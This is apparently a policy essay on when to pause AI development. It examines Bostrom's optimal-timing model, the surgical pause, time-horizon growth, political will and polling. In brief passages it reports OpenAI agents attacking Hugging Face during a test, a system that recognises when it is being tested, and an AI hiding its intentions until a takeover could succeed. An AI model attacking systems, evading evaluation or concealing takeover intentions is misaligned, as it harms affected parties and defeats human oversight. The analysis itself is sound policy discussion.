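In Bostrom's model, a higher starting risk never shortens the wait, but faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten it. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, a year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk but does as much harm as adding 1.25 points, so waiting makes things worse. If the risk falls by 99% a year, almost all of it is gone within a year, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest waits come at rates in between, when each year removes enough risk to justify waiting but the work takes many years. For a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by just under 8% a year.

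In the model, a pause is only worthwhile if safety researchers make progress during it. People who think safety research is nearly hopeless will therefore find little support in the model for a very long pause. With no progress at all, the best choice is to launch at once, or never to launch if the risk is high enough.

### Discounting and death rates

Many people care less about benefits the further in the future they are. Bostrom represents this with a yearly discount rate, ρ, which changes m₀ + r in the formula to m₀ + r + ρ. A 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years in the case with 50% risk and 10% progress, because it removes much of the value of the centuries of extra life but leaves most of the weight of the danger of dying at launch.

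If Bostrom also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If he then adds that people value each extra year less the more years they already have, it rises to 8.4. These changes are fairly modest, and he concludes that such refinements don't overturn the basic result.

That is much less true when safety progress is slow. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the same four versions of the model give waits of 0, 29.1, 0 and 4.4 years. At that rate of progress, the answer depends heavily on assumptions about how people value the future.

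The death rate matters because it determines how much people lose by waiting. The basic formula gives a wait of 15.3 years for someone who expects to live another 80 years, again assuming 50% risk and 10% progress. For someone with ten years left, it gives about four months. Bostrom accepts that no single date suits everyone, and that old, ill and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch. He thinks the best date would probably be earlier still if policy gave extra weight to the worst off.

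### Fast first, then a short pause

The basic equation assumes that risk falls at a steady rate and that someone could launch AGI today. A more elaborate version drops both assumptions. In Phase 1, AGI doesn't exist yet and safety researchers study weaker systems. Phase 2 begins when a developer is able to deploy AGI and ends when the developer deploys it. During Phase 2, researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns.

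In all eight of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of Phase 2 and 25% a year for the next twelve months. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. Progress in Phase 1 is 5% or 10% a year. Three of the scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these pauses before full deployment:

| Length of Phase 1 | Pause if risk starts at 5% | Pause if it starts at 20% | Pause if it starts at 50% | Pause if it starts at 80% |
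|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (5% progress in the later five years) | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years at 10% progress | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 years at 10% progress | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

In the five-year scenario, the risk falls from 50% to about 30% by the time AGI becomes available. A 1.3-year pause then halves it to about 15%. Adding the same 1.3 years to Phase 1 instead would have reduced the 30% only to about 26%.

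This apparently strong support for a late pause depends on a burst of progress that Bostrom built into the model. During the first 3.6 months of the burst, safety research reduces risk about 11 times as fast as in Phase 1, which is close to Davidson's tentative guess of ten. Readers who doubt that better AI will speed up safety research that much have reason to doubt this result too.

The lengths of the pauses also depend heavily on Bostrom's assumptions. Across the eight scenarios and seven levels of starting risk, the model gives a pause in 44 cases. In 32 of them, the pause ends when one of the stages of progress ends, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Bostrom chose the lengths of those stages for illustration, so a finding of 1.3 years is much less precise than it sounds.

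The advice to move fast first comes from letting the planner shorten Phase 1. Suppose Phase 1 would normally last ten years with 5% progress, and the risk starts at 50%. The planner's best choice is to skip Phase 1, pause for 1.3 years and launch. The risk at launch is then about 26%, compared with 16% for a planner who waits the full ten years and then pauses. But at the model's death rate, about 22% of people would die during those ten years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if Phase 1 would last five years and the starting risk is 80%, the planner's best choice is to use all five years and then pause for another 2.2.

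Background death rates could also change when AGI arrives. In the five-year scenario with 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.1 years if medicine has already cut death rates to the level that AGI would bring. Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely raise death rates, for example because nearly finished systems help people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubles, the best pause stays at 1.3 years for 50% starting risk but falls from 3.0 to 1.3 years for 80%.

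In another version of the model, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns from tests. Each test has a chance of failure equal to the current risk, so a very dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. The planner launches sooner after passes and later after failures. In the five-year scenario, testing raises the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In other scenarios, testing shortens the wait because good results make further delay unnecessary.

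Bostrom concludes that developers should follow a rule for deciding when to launch based on the evidence they get, instead of choosing a date in advance. This is sensible, but it requires tests that work, and those are hard to make when a system can recognise that it is being tested, as Astra often can.

### Fourteen ways to do harm

Bostrom lists fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm that the equations leave out. For example, the dangerous work could continue underground, in less cooperative countries, or in military projects exempt from the rules. Countries could cheat on an international agreement or fight over accusations of cheating. Badly designed regulation could add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the main risks.

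A pause that did stop development could also do harm. It would prolong the world's exposure to dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced, including those from existing AI. It could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. Bostrom also lists compute overhang as a risk, and shares Barnett's worries that a pause could become permanent or lead towards totalitarianism.

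The remaining harms are mostly political. Like Davidson, Bostrom fears that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later. People who warn about AI may lose credibility if governments ignore them and no catastrophe follows. A campaign for a pause could also draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value and intensify the race, push some supporters into extremism, or unite AI companies against safety researchers.

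Bostrom calls these dangers "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. He also accepts that even a failed campaign might increase funding for safety research.

Bostrom's preferred pause, in which a leading developer uses up some of its lead, resembles Alexander's surgical pause. It has fewer of these problems because it requires no enforcement body and ends by itself. A government moratorium could last longer, but would be more likely to outlast its purpose. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

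### Future people

The most heated objection in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was that it leaves out future people. One critic compared this view to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying, and said that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. The critic also complained that Bostrom often writes as if his conclusions held in general, when they depend on this one moral assumption.

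Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that this viewpoint is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately, just as he studied the value of future generations in earlier papers. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The critic answered that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to human extinction.

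The critic is right that the answer depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose instead that people cared only about whether humanity survived, and that all threats other than AI together had a 0.1% chance of ending it each year until a successful launch, and none afterwards. If AI risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay would be about 38 years instead of 9.4. The 0.1% is invented, but any similarly low figure would favour decades of delay.

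Another commenter pointed out that the model treats a 26% chance of everyone dying as equivalent to the certain death of 26% of people. Most people would think the first is worse, because it could end humanity. Bostrom replied that there may still be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing a random group differently from allowing technology to advance.

### Whose operation is it?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes and consent, and lets a social planner decide whether and when to operate. He also argued that a count of life-years misses other things people want, such as happy children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. He predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to argue for faster AI development.

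In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that analysing the options can help regardless of who ought to decide. He thought concern for children favoured a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one. He also thought AI could help people understand the world better. He had left the wish for the world not to end for possible future work. He accepted that people might well misquote him.

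This defends the analysis but doesn't settle the problem of consent. Nobody can opt out of the launch of superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. If a 75-year-old wants to launch this year and a 20-year-old wants to wait 15 years, we can't work out from the average life expectancy whose wishes should prevail.

### Assumptions about mortality

The model assumes that superintelligence would add more than a thousand years to the average life, which nobody can check in advance. If the gain were only 20 years, Bostrom calculates that the highest risk worth taking to launch now rather than never would fall from 97% to 33%. He doesn't recalculate the best delay for this smaller gain, but his formula gives 19.5 years instead of 9.4 in the case with 50% risk and 10% progress.

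Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is also too high for a short wait. It is an average over people's remaining lives, and most of those deaths are decades away. The 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. With today's death rate, the same case gives a wait of about 20 years. People would age while they waited, so the best answer is probably between 9.4 and 20 years.

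One reader asked why Bostrom treated medical progress without superintelligence as a side case, since it might also save many of the people now alive. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, but said it had been slow so far. He hoped AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

Other readers objected that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including them would favour more caution. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a launch less dangerous than the model assumes.

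### Can the planner count on being able to pause?

Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls when AGI arrives, and that the ideal timing may not be achievable. He says he has discussed timing "as if the world had a knob for different dates". But he makes these points in the text around the model. The equations assume that the planner gets a pause of whatever length it chooses, and none of them includes a chance that the pause won't happen.

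The advice to move fast first is much weaker if a later pause may not be possible. In the ten-year example, a planner who can't pause has to launch at a risk of 50% after skipping Phase 1, compared with about 30% after taking the full ten years. Bostrom hopes that company leaders or policymakers will be more focused on sound decisions when the time comes to pause, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is.

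The shorter of the model's two most common pauses is 3.6 months, which is already longer than the lead that one American company seems to have over the next. A pause of 1.3 years is more than twice the likely American lead over China. The longer pauses would therefore require the kind of agreement that Bostrom thinks carries more dangers.

The model also can't show whether to pause now. The planner can shorten Phase 1 but can't extend it, so Bostrom never compares an early pause with a late one.

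Finally, in Bostrom's model, AI can cause the catastrophe only at launch. In the version with a higher death rate, nearly finished systems make the world more dangerous, but they never escape and take over before deployment. Bostrom published the model five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If AGI could do something similar during Phase 2, the months of study that make a late pause valuable would also be dangerous.

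## If only one short pause is possible, when should it be used?

Bostrom's planner can always pause later, but a real government or company that passes up a pause now may never get another chance. If the world will pause at most once, and briefly, a late pause must be valuable enough to justify the risk that it never happens.

### The surgical pause

The main argument for waiting, known as the case for a "surgical pause", is that alignment research goes better with advanced models to experiment on, so the best six months to pause are the last six before dangerous AI arrives (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

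The right length depends on how far behind rivals are, since they would keep working during the pause and eventually catch up. Alexander wrote that if the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the right length would seem to be 1.9999 years. That would give the West almost all the available research time and still let it finish ahead.

A leading company can carry out this kind of pause alone, and Alexander noted that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised to do so when the time came, "with varying levels of believability". According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company that holds back a finished model mostly loses sales and reputation, while a surgical pause would require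 it to stop improving its models too.

The difficulty is that perhaps nobody will know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is. Supporters suggest being very conservative about both, but conservative margins quickly shorten a pause that is already short. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is six months and the United States keeps two in reserve in case the estimate is wrong. If researchers then need two months to set up their projects, only two months remain for research.

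Using the whole lead for the pause would also be a mistake, because the developer would have none left if it found a new problem afterward. Pausing for 1.9999 years of a two-year lead is therefore too long, even when everyone knows the exact size of the lead.

### A rule for waiting

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, shows how likely the later pause has to be. Let E be the value of pausing early, L the value of pausing later, and q the chance that the later pause still happens in time. Waiting is better if

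q × L > E, or equivalently q > E / L

The table applies this to the estimates of how much more a later month might be worth. The last column assumes a two-year wait and a constant risk of losing the later pause.

| Value of the later pause, compared with one now | Chance it must have of happening in time | Highest yearly risk of losing it that still justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times | 74% | 14% |
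| 2.7 times | 37% | 39% |
| 10 times | 10% | 68% |

If a later month of pause is worth ten times as much as an earlier one, as Davidson tentatively guesses, waiting makes sense even if the later pause will probably never happen. If AI already doubles the speed of safety research, a later month is worth only 1.35 times as much, so waiting makes sense only if the later pause is quite likely.

Recent evidence gives some reason to doubt the higher figure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a central part of safety research, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They may improve a lot in two years, but a factor of ten would require that improvement.

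For a later pause to happen in time, people have to recognise the danger soon enough, still be willing to stop, and manage to stop before it is too late. If each step has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, q is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Waiting for a pause worth 2.7 times as much is justified only if q is above about 37%, so 34% is slightly too low, even though each step will probably succeed.

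The rule also assumes that an early pause is certain to be available. This is true for a chief executive who can halt training at their own company, but not for a campaigner. If a campaign for a pause now has a 20% chance of success, its expected value is 0.2 × E, and a later pause worth 2.7 times as much needs a 7.4% chance of success to match it. So the same facts could justify the executive in stopping today and the campaigner in preparing for a later pause.

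A pause could also start at some point between today and the last moment. Suppose that a pause now has a value of 1, and that this value is multiplied by 1.64 for each year of waiting, reaching 2.7 after two years. Suppose also that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive just after one, two or three years.

| Start of the pause | Value if it happens in time | Chance that danger hasn't arrived | Expected value | Expected value with a 20% yearly risk that the chance to pause disappears |
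|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After 1 year | 1.64 | 100% | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| After 2 years | 2.70 | 67% | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| After 3 years | 4.44 | 33% | 1.48 | 0.76 |

If the chance to pause is certain to last, starting after two years is best, but only slightly better than starting after one. If there is a 20% yearly risk of losing that chance, it is best to start after one year, and if the yearly risk is 40%, it is best to start now. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a single pause should usually begin near the earliest date when dangerous AI is plausible, rather than the most likely date.

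In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI takes the view that the earliest plausible date is already here. It follows a principle it attributes to Stuart Russell, that when a deadline is uncertain, we should do what would be best if the shortest one applied. Taken literally, this would always favour stopping today, because there is always some tiny chance of immediate disaster. But the principle does reflect a real asymmetry, since a pause that comes too early achieves less than it could have, while one that comes too late may achieve nothing.

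Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. For supporters of the surgical pause, even a modest chance of recursive self-improvement that soon is a reason to prepare now.

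### Recognising the danger in time

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell when a company has reached a danger point. The company had drawn a line at the stage where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, Anthropic planned to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happened inside its own AI development. In August it said that it didn't believe its models had reached the line, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

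METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October to examine this claim, and published its findings on 5 November. By October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as suggesting that Anthropic had already crossed its line.

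She may be right, but the range includes speeds on both sides of the line. Anthropic could also have been right in August and crossed the line by October. The public can't judge this because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. A trigger for a surgical pause would have the same problem. If outsiders with 11 weeks of unusually good access can't tell whether progress is 1.3 or 3 times as fast, a rule to stop at twice the speed won't make it clear when to stop.

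The people following the question most closely had also expected less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial increase, and Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Underestimating acceleration in this way could cause a surgical pause to start too late, though one surprise doesn't prove that experts will always be late.

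Anyone relying on released models would notice even later. METR's data included three internal models that were better than anything Anthropic had released. With the public models alone, one could still argue that the overall rate of progress hadn't changed. When Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, outsiders were at least four months behind the company in knowing what its models could do. Embedded evaluators would narrow that gap, but they would still have to persuade someone with the power to stop development.

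### Money and political will

Stopping becomes more expensive as AI becomes more useful. Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News calls the largest share sale of its kind in history. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

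Investors don't necessarily object to a short delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its six-week delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the delay's effect on the price is unknown. OpenAI said it wouldn't go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. But six weeks costs far less than six months, and a company close to building AI that can replace most office workers would have much more to lose from a delay.

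At that point its executives would know that pausing meant a loss but be unsure how dangerous it was to continue, so they would have a strong incentive to believe the danger was small. Their test results would rarely be clear enough to prove them wrong. A late pause could also be harder to enforce, because research that now takes a large team might by then take one person and a capable model, which inspectors would find much harder to detect.

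Political will could grow, however. Many people already dislike AI, and large job losses would probably make them more willing to restrict it. Companies can also change their positions quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. This is good evidence that q need not fall every year.

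But endorsing a slower pace is easier than giving something up to achieve it. The September consensus formed days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI, and by early December it had not produced a joint pause. If political will rises sharply after an alarming event and then fades, the pause has to be ready to start while people are still alarmed.

### How long does it take to stop?

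AI continues to improve between the decision to stop and the moment when everyone has stopped. One way to measure this uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If the time horizon doubles every D months and stopping takes d months, then

growth before the stop = 2^(d/D)

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold during a six-month delay and eightfold during a year's delay. Suppose governments want to stop before AI can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. If stopping takes six months, they have to decide when AI can do 57-hour tasks. If it takes a year, they have to decide at 20 hours, when the danger will look much less pressing.

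The result depends on the doubling time, and estimates of it have fallen. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated 131 days for models since 2023, using a revised set of tasks. Newsroom America reports four months for the version of the plot that METR replaced in November.

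| Doubling time | Growth during a six-month delay | Growth during a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 131 days | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the true doubling time is within 10% of four months, a six-month delay allows 2.6-fold to 3.2-fold growth. The people METR timed on the harder tasks may also have been more skilled, a bias that the reanalysis couldn't test and that might matter more.

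The time horizons themselves are much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. With a four-month doubling time, that is almost five months of progress, so people could pause nearly five months earlier or later than they intended, even if they knew the trend exactly.

The meaning of a 2.8-fold increase is also unclear. Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check whether longer tasks are harder for AI in a regular way (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks barely get harder as they get longer. So moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship is more regular outside that range, which makes the calculation more reasonable for current models, but the calculation is still a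 guess for tasks longer than those researchers have measured.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. He cites OpenAI data in which the tasks that its models complete 80% of the time are far shorter than METR's trend would suggest, and their length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. He thinks tests favour tidy tasks because a computer can easily mark them right or wrong.

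This is a strong reason not to use the formula to predict when AI will automate research or office work. It is less reassuring about hacking, because success there is usually easy to recognise and practice on tidy tasks may carry over well. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to address some of these problems. The formula is best used to choose a safety margin, and a cautious planner would use the faster estimates.

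### Can a government stop in time?

The delay depends mainly on who has to stop. OpenAI shut down its riskiest work immediately after the Hugging Face attack. An international agreement usually takes years, because governments have to agree on terms and on how to verify compliance. Major climate treaties have taken a decade or more.

A single government can sometimes move much faster. In mid-2026 the US government restricted the use of Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. This changed the minds of some people who had expected any government action to take years. Only a few American companies train frontier models, so after a frightening enough warning shot the president could tell them all to stop and let officials work out the details later. This would achieve much of what a carefully designed pause would. If stopping them took a month, the time horizon would grow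 by only about 19% in the meantime.

The restrictions in 2026 are limited evidence for this, because they affected the use or release of models but let companies keep developing better ones. Holding back a release without stopping development can make things worse, since fewer outsiders examine the most capable models. The 2014 halt to US funding for virus experiments is closer to what a government would have to do, since the White House imposed it quickly and put off writing the rules.

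No one can rely on a useful warning, either. An AI system capable of taking over would have a reason to hide its intentions until it was confident of success. Incidents involving less capable systems have already provided warnings, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but a government has to decide which incident is serious enough to justify stopping an industry.

The time it takes to stop is therefore a strong objection to delaying an international pause, but a weaker objection to delaying a national one. If the United States could stop its companies within weeks, it could use its lead of roughly half a year to negotiate with China. It would have to start preparing for those talks much earlier, because six months is very little time to agree on inspections.

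### Now, on a fixed date, or later?

People who argue about pausing "now" or "later" sometimes confuse the date of an agreement with the date the pause begins. Companies or governments could agree today to stop as soon as possible, on a fixed date, or at some unspecified later time.

Stopping as soon as possible is the simplest option. Nobody has to identify the last safe moment, and the parties can't lose their nerve while waiting for it. Lifland favours this option. If subsequent talks with China failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without letting China win.

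But "as soon as possible" is a vague promise. Companies can't safely stop every training job immediately, and each would have an incentive to delay. A rival couldn't easily tell whether a company was stalling or had a real technical problem. The parties could avoid this by agreeing to stop within two weeks, but they would then have a fixed date.

A fixed date makes it easier to see who has broken the agreement. Any large company could make a particular date the obvious choice, even if, as some people object, no future date stands out now. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop all frontier training by a particular day if OpenAI promised the same. Once both had announced the date, other companies and governments could organise around it.

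AI companies already accept common deadlines for commitments smaller than a pause. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. This shows that direct competitors can agree on a timetable within a government framework, but they might not accept a date for a pause, which would cost them much more than hiring an auditor.

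The main danger of a fixed date is that companies will race to get as far as possible before the pause. They could borrow money, hire more staff and buy more chips. The United States did something similar before its nuclear testing moratorium, carrying out 37 tests, some of them very small, between 12 September and 30 October 1958, just before the moratorium was due to begin.

Public pressure might keep AI companies from sprinting openly before a pause, as might employees who worry about safety and don't want their friends to think badly of them. But an extra order of chips would be hard to tell from ordinary growth. Starting the pause soon after announcing it is a better protection. If companies work 20% faster than usual until the pause starts, they gain 1.2 months of extra progress with six months' notice and about three days with two weeks' notice.

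An agreement to stop at an unspecified time is the easiest kind to sign, because nobody has to give up anything yet, but it is also the easiest to evade. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commitment may be sincere, but it includes no test, date or independent judge. Anthropic would have to decide against its own commercial interest when it had the most to lose.

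A conditional pause is more definite because it names a trigger. Its supporters expect more people to back it than an immediate stop, since most would agree not to build a system that had proved dangerous. They also expect people to accept a longer pause once the evidence of danger is clearer. The trigger would need to be set well below the danger limit to leave time to stop. For example, if stopping takes six months and the time horizon doubles every four, the trigger has to be set at about 35% of the limit. Someone other than the developer should run the tests, because a company that wants to continue can search less hard for evidence that would stop it.

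The best way to time a single short pause is probably to combine a date with a trigger. The parties would agree now on the latest start date, and the trigger could only make the pause start earlier. They would give up some of the value of waiting until the last moment, but the pause would not depend on anyone recognising that moment.

A start date about two months away might be a reasonable compromise for a pause that doesn't need a new treaty. If companies worked 20% faster until then, they would gain about 12 days of progress. Researchers could use the two months to set up, and a fixed date would give companies a reason to let them.

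## Does an early pause use up political will or create it?

The case for waiting is strongest if the world will pause only once. If it might pause twice, an early pause is a mistake only when it makes the later one much less likely or much less useful. Some people think it would, because an early pause would use up limited political will. Others think pausing once would build political will for pausing again.

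The rule for a single pause extends easily to two. As before, E is the value of pausing early, L is the value of pausing later, and q is the chance that the later pause happens in time if nobody pauses now. Let r be the chance that it happens after an early pause. Waiting is worth q × L on average and pausing early is worth E + r × L, so pausing early is better if

E > (q − r) × L

q − r is how much an early pause lowers the chance of a later one. If that chance stays the same, any useful early pause is worth having. If an early pause rules out a later one, r is zero and the formula reduces to the rule for a single pause. If it makes a later pause more likely, the early pause would be worth having even if nobody did any useful work during it.

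The table uses the same three estimates of how much more a later pause might be worth.

| Value of the later pause, compared with one now | Largest fall in its chance that an early pause can justify | Lowest acceptable r if q is 50% | Lowest acceptable r if q is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times | 74 percentage points | Any | 6% |
| 2.7 times | 37 percentage points | 13% | 43% |
| 10 times | 10 percentage points | 40% | 70% |

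At the middle estimate, an early pause could cut the chance of a later one from 80% to 43% and still break even. So anyone who opposes an early pause on political grounds has to believe either that it would severely reduce the chance of a later pause or that a later pause would be worth many times as much as an early one.

The formula adds the values of the two pauses, but these might overlap, because researchers could use the early pause for work they would otherwise have done in the later one. A modest overlap changes little. If q and r are both 50%, the later pause is worth 2.7, and the overlap is 0.5, then pausing early is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 2.1, compared with 1.35 for waiting. The early pause could also make the later one more useful, as Dai expects.

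### Political capital and cheaper policies

Shulman opposed an early pause partly because he thought campaigners would have to give up better policies to get it. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that even if a six-month pause did some good, it would be "quite far down the list" of things he would ask policymakers for. He thought it would infuriate people who think AI is mostly beneficial and make AI only slightly safer. He would rather ask for intense work on alignment and for governments to be able to supervise AI companies and limit the worst corner-cutting. Some of these measures would also help against bioterrorism, misinformation or AI-assisted coups, so people who don't worry about rogue AI could support them.

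He was enthusiastic about President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on the training of powerful new models. It hardly slowed anyone down, and it would help the government notice when a pause was necessary.

Polls suggest that other policies would meet less resistance. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. According to Gallup, 97% want rules for AI safety and security, and 72% want independent experts to test systems. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for such policies, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative it offered.

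But cheap policies can also be cheap to repeal. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Shulman also expects political will to grow, with much more momentum for strong measures once there is clear evidence that AI has reached spectacular capabilities. If that evidence would create so much new support, it is unclear why a short pause years earlier would use that support up. An early voluntary pause does use up the lead of the companies that stop, which was a large part of his worry. But a law that stopped every company in a country would keep them from losing their lead to domestic competitors.

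The remaining danger is that an early pause discredits the next one, as Davidson fears. If nothing visible comes of it, opponents could describe it as a panic over chatbots. Officials often get blamed for preparing for a disaster that doesn't arrive. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. He may have been right to prepare, given what he knew, but politicians notice what happened to him.

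Organisers can reduce this danger by announcing what the pause is for and publishing the results, though some results are easier to show than others. When OpenAI's agents found flaws in widely used software during the September pause, anyone could see why the pause was useful. Six months of basic alignment research might be worth far more but produce nothing the public would recognise as an achievement.

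### Practice, machinery and asking

By mid-2026 some AI safety researchers were arguing that an early pause would make a later one much more likely. They think many people don't support a pause because they assume it is impossible, and that one real pause would show it can be done. It would also leave behind inspectors, legal powers and experienced officials. The researchers want governments to have this practice because stopping AI might one day be the most important thing a government does.

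They add that the public dislikes AI but feels powerless to affect it. There is some evidence for this sense of powerlessness. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe, yet most still expected someone to build superhuman AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A successful pause might give these voters more faith in the government, but a badly run one would reinforce their doubts.

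One reply is that doubt about the danger has held back support for a pause more than doubt about the government has. On this view, support will grow as models improve, whether or not anyone pauses first. By September 2026, 73% of the Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That concern arose without a pause, although people can worry about future AI without thinking it will be dangerous soon.

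Another reply is that governments can do much of the preparation for a pause without pausing. They can keep records of advanced chips, develop ways to verify that training has stopped, and pass laws that let them stop it. Some people who think the best time to pause is more than a year away want this work to start immediately.

Preparation is probably the best compromise between the two sides, but it can't teach everything a real pause would. Only a real halt would show which projects companies would claim were exempt, or whether their staff would find useful work. And governments may not bother to build inspection systems for a pause that nobody has scheduled.

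Some campaigners reject the argument about when to pause. They say getting a pause at any time requires asking for one now, because nobody can create public demand on a chosen date, and the idea becomes more popular as people get used to it. Critics reply that campaigners could ask now for a conditional pause. They also worry that demanding an immediate pause could alienate people who would have supported a later one.

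A failed campaign for an early pause can change the chance of a later one, and this side effect can matter as much as the campaign's chance of success. Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of winning an early pause worth 1, a later pause is worth 2.7, and winning the early pause wouldn't change the chance of a later one. The chance of winning adds 0.05 to the expected value. If failure lowers the chance of a later pause by two percentage points, it subtracts 0.95 × 0.02 × 2.7, or about 0.05, so the campaign achieves about nothing on average. If failure raises that chance by two points, the campaign is worth about 0.10, twice what it would be worth without the side effect.

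The open letter of 2023 is the best-known call for a pause that failed. In the following years, some people cited it as an example of crying wolf. But it doesn't seem to have discredited the idea of a pause, since by September 2026 the heads of the biggest AI companies were endorsing slower development. The idea might have spread faster without the letter, though it's hard to see why.

### Thirty percent or two-thirds?

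Three polls asked about the pace of AI in quite different ways. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers the summer of 2025. Quinnipiac and the Associated Press-NORC Center polled Americans in the last week of September 2026. Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) report the AP-NORC results.

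| Dates and sample | What the poll asked | Answers |
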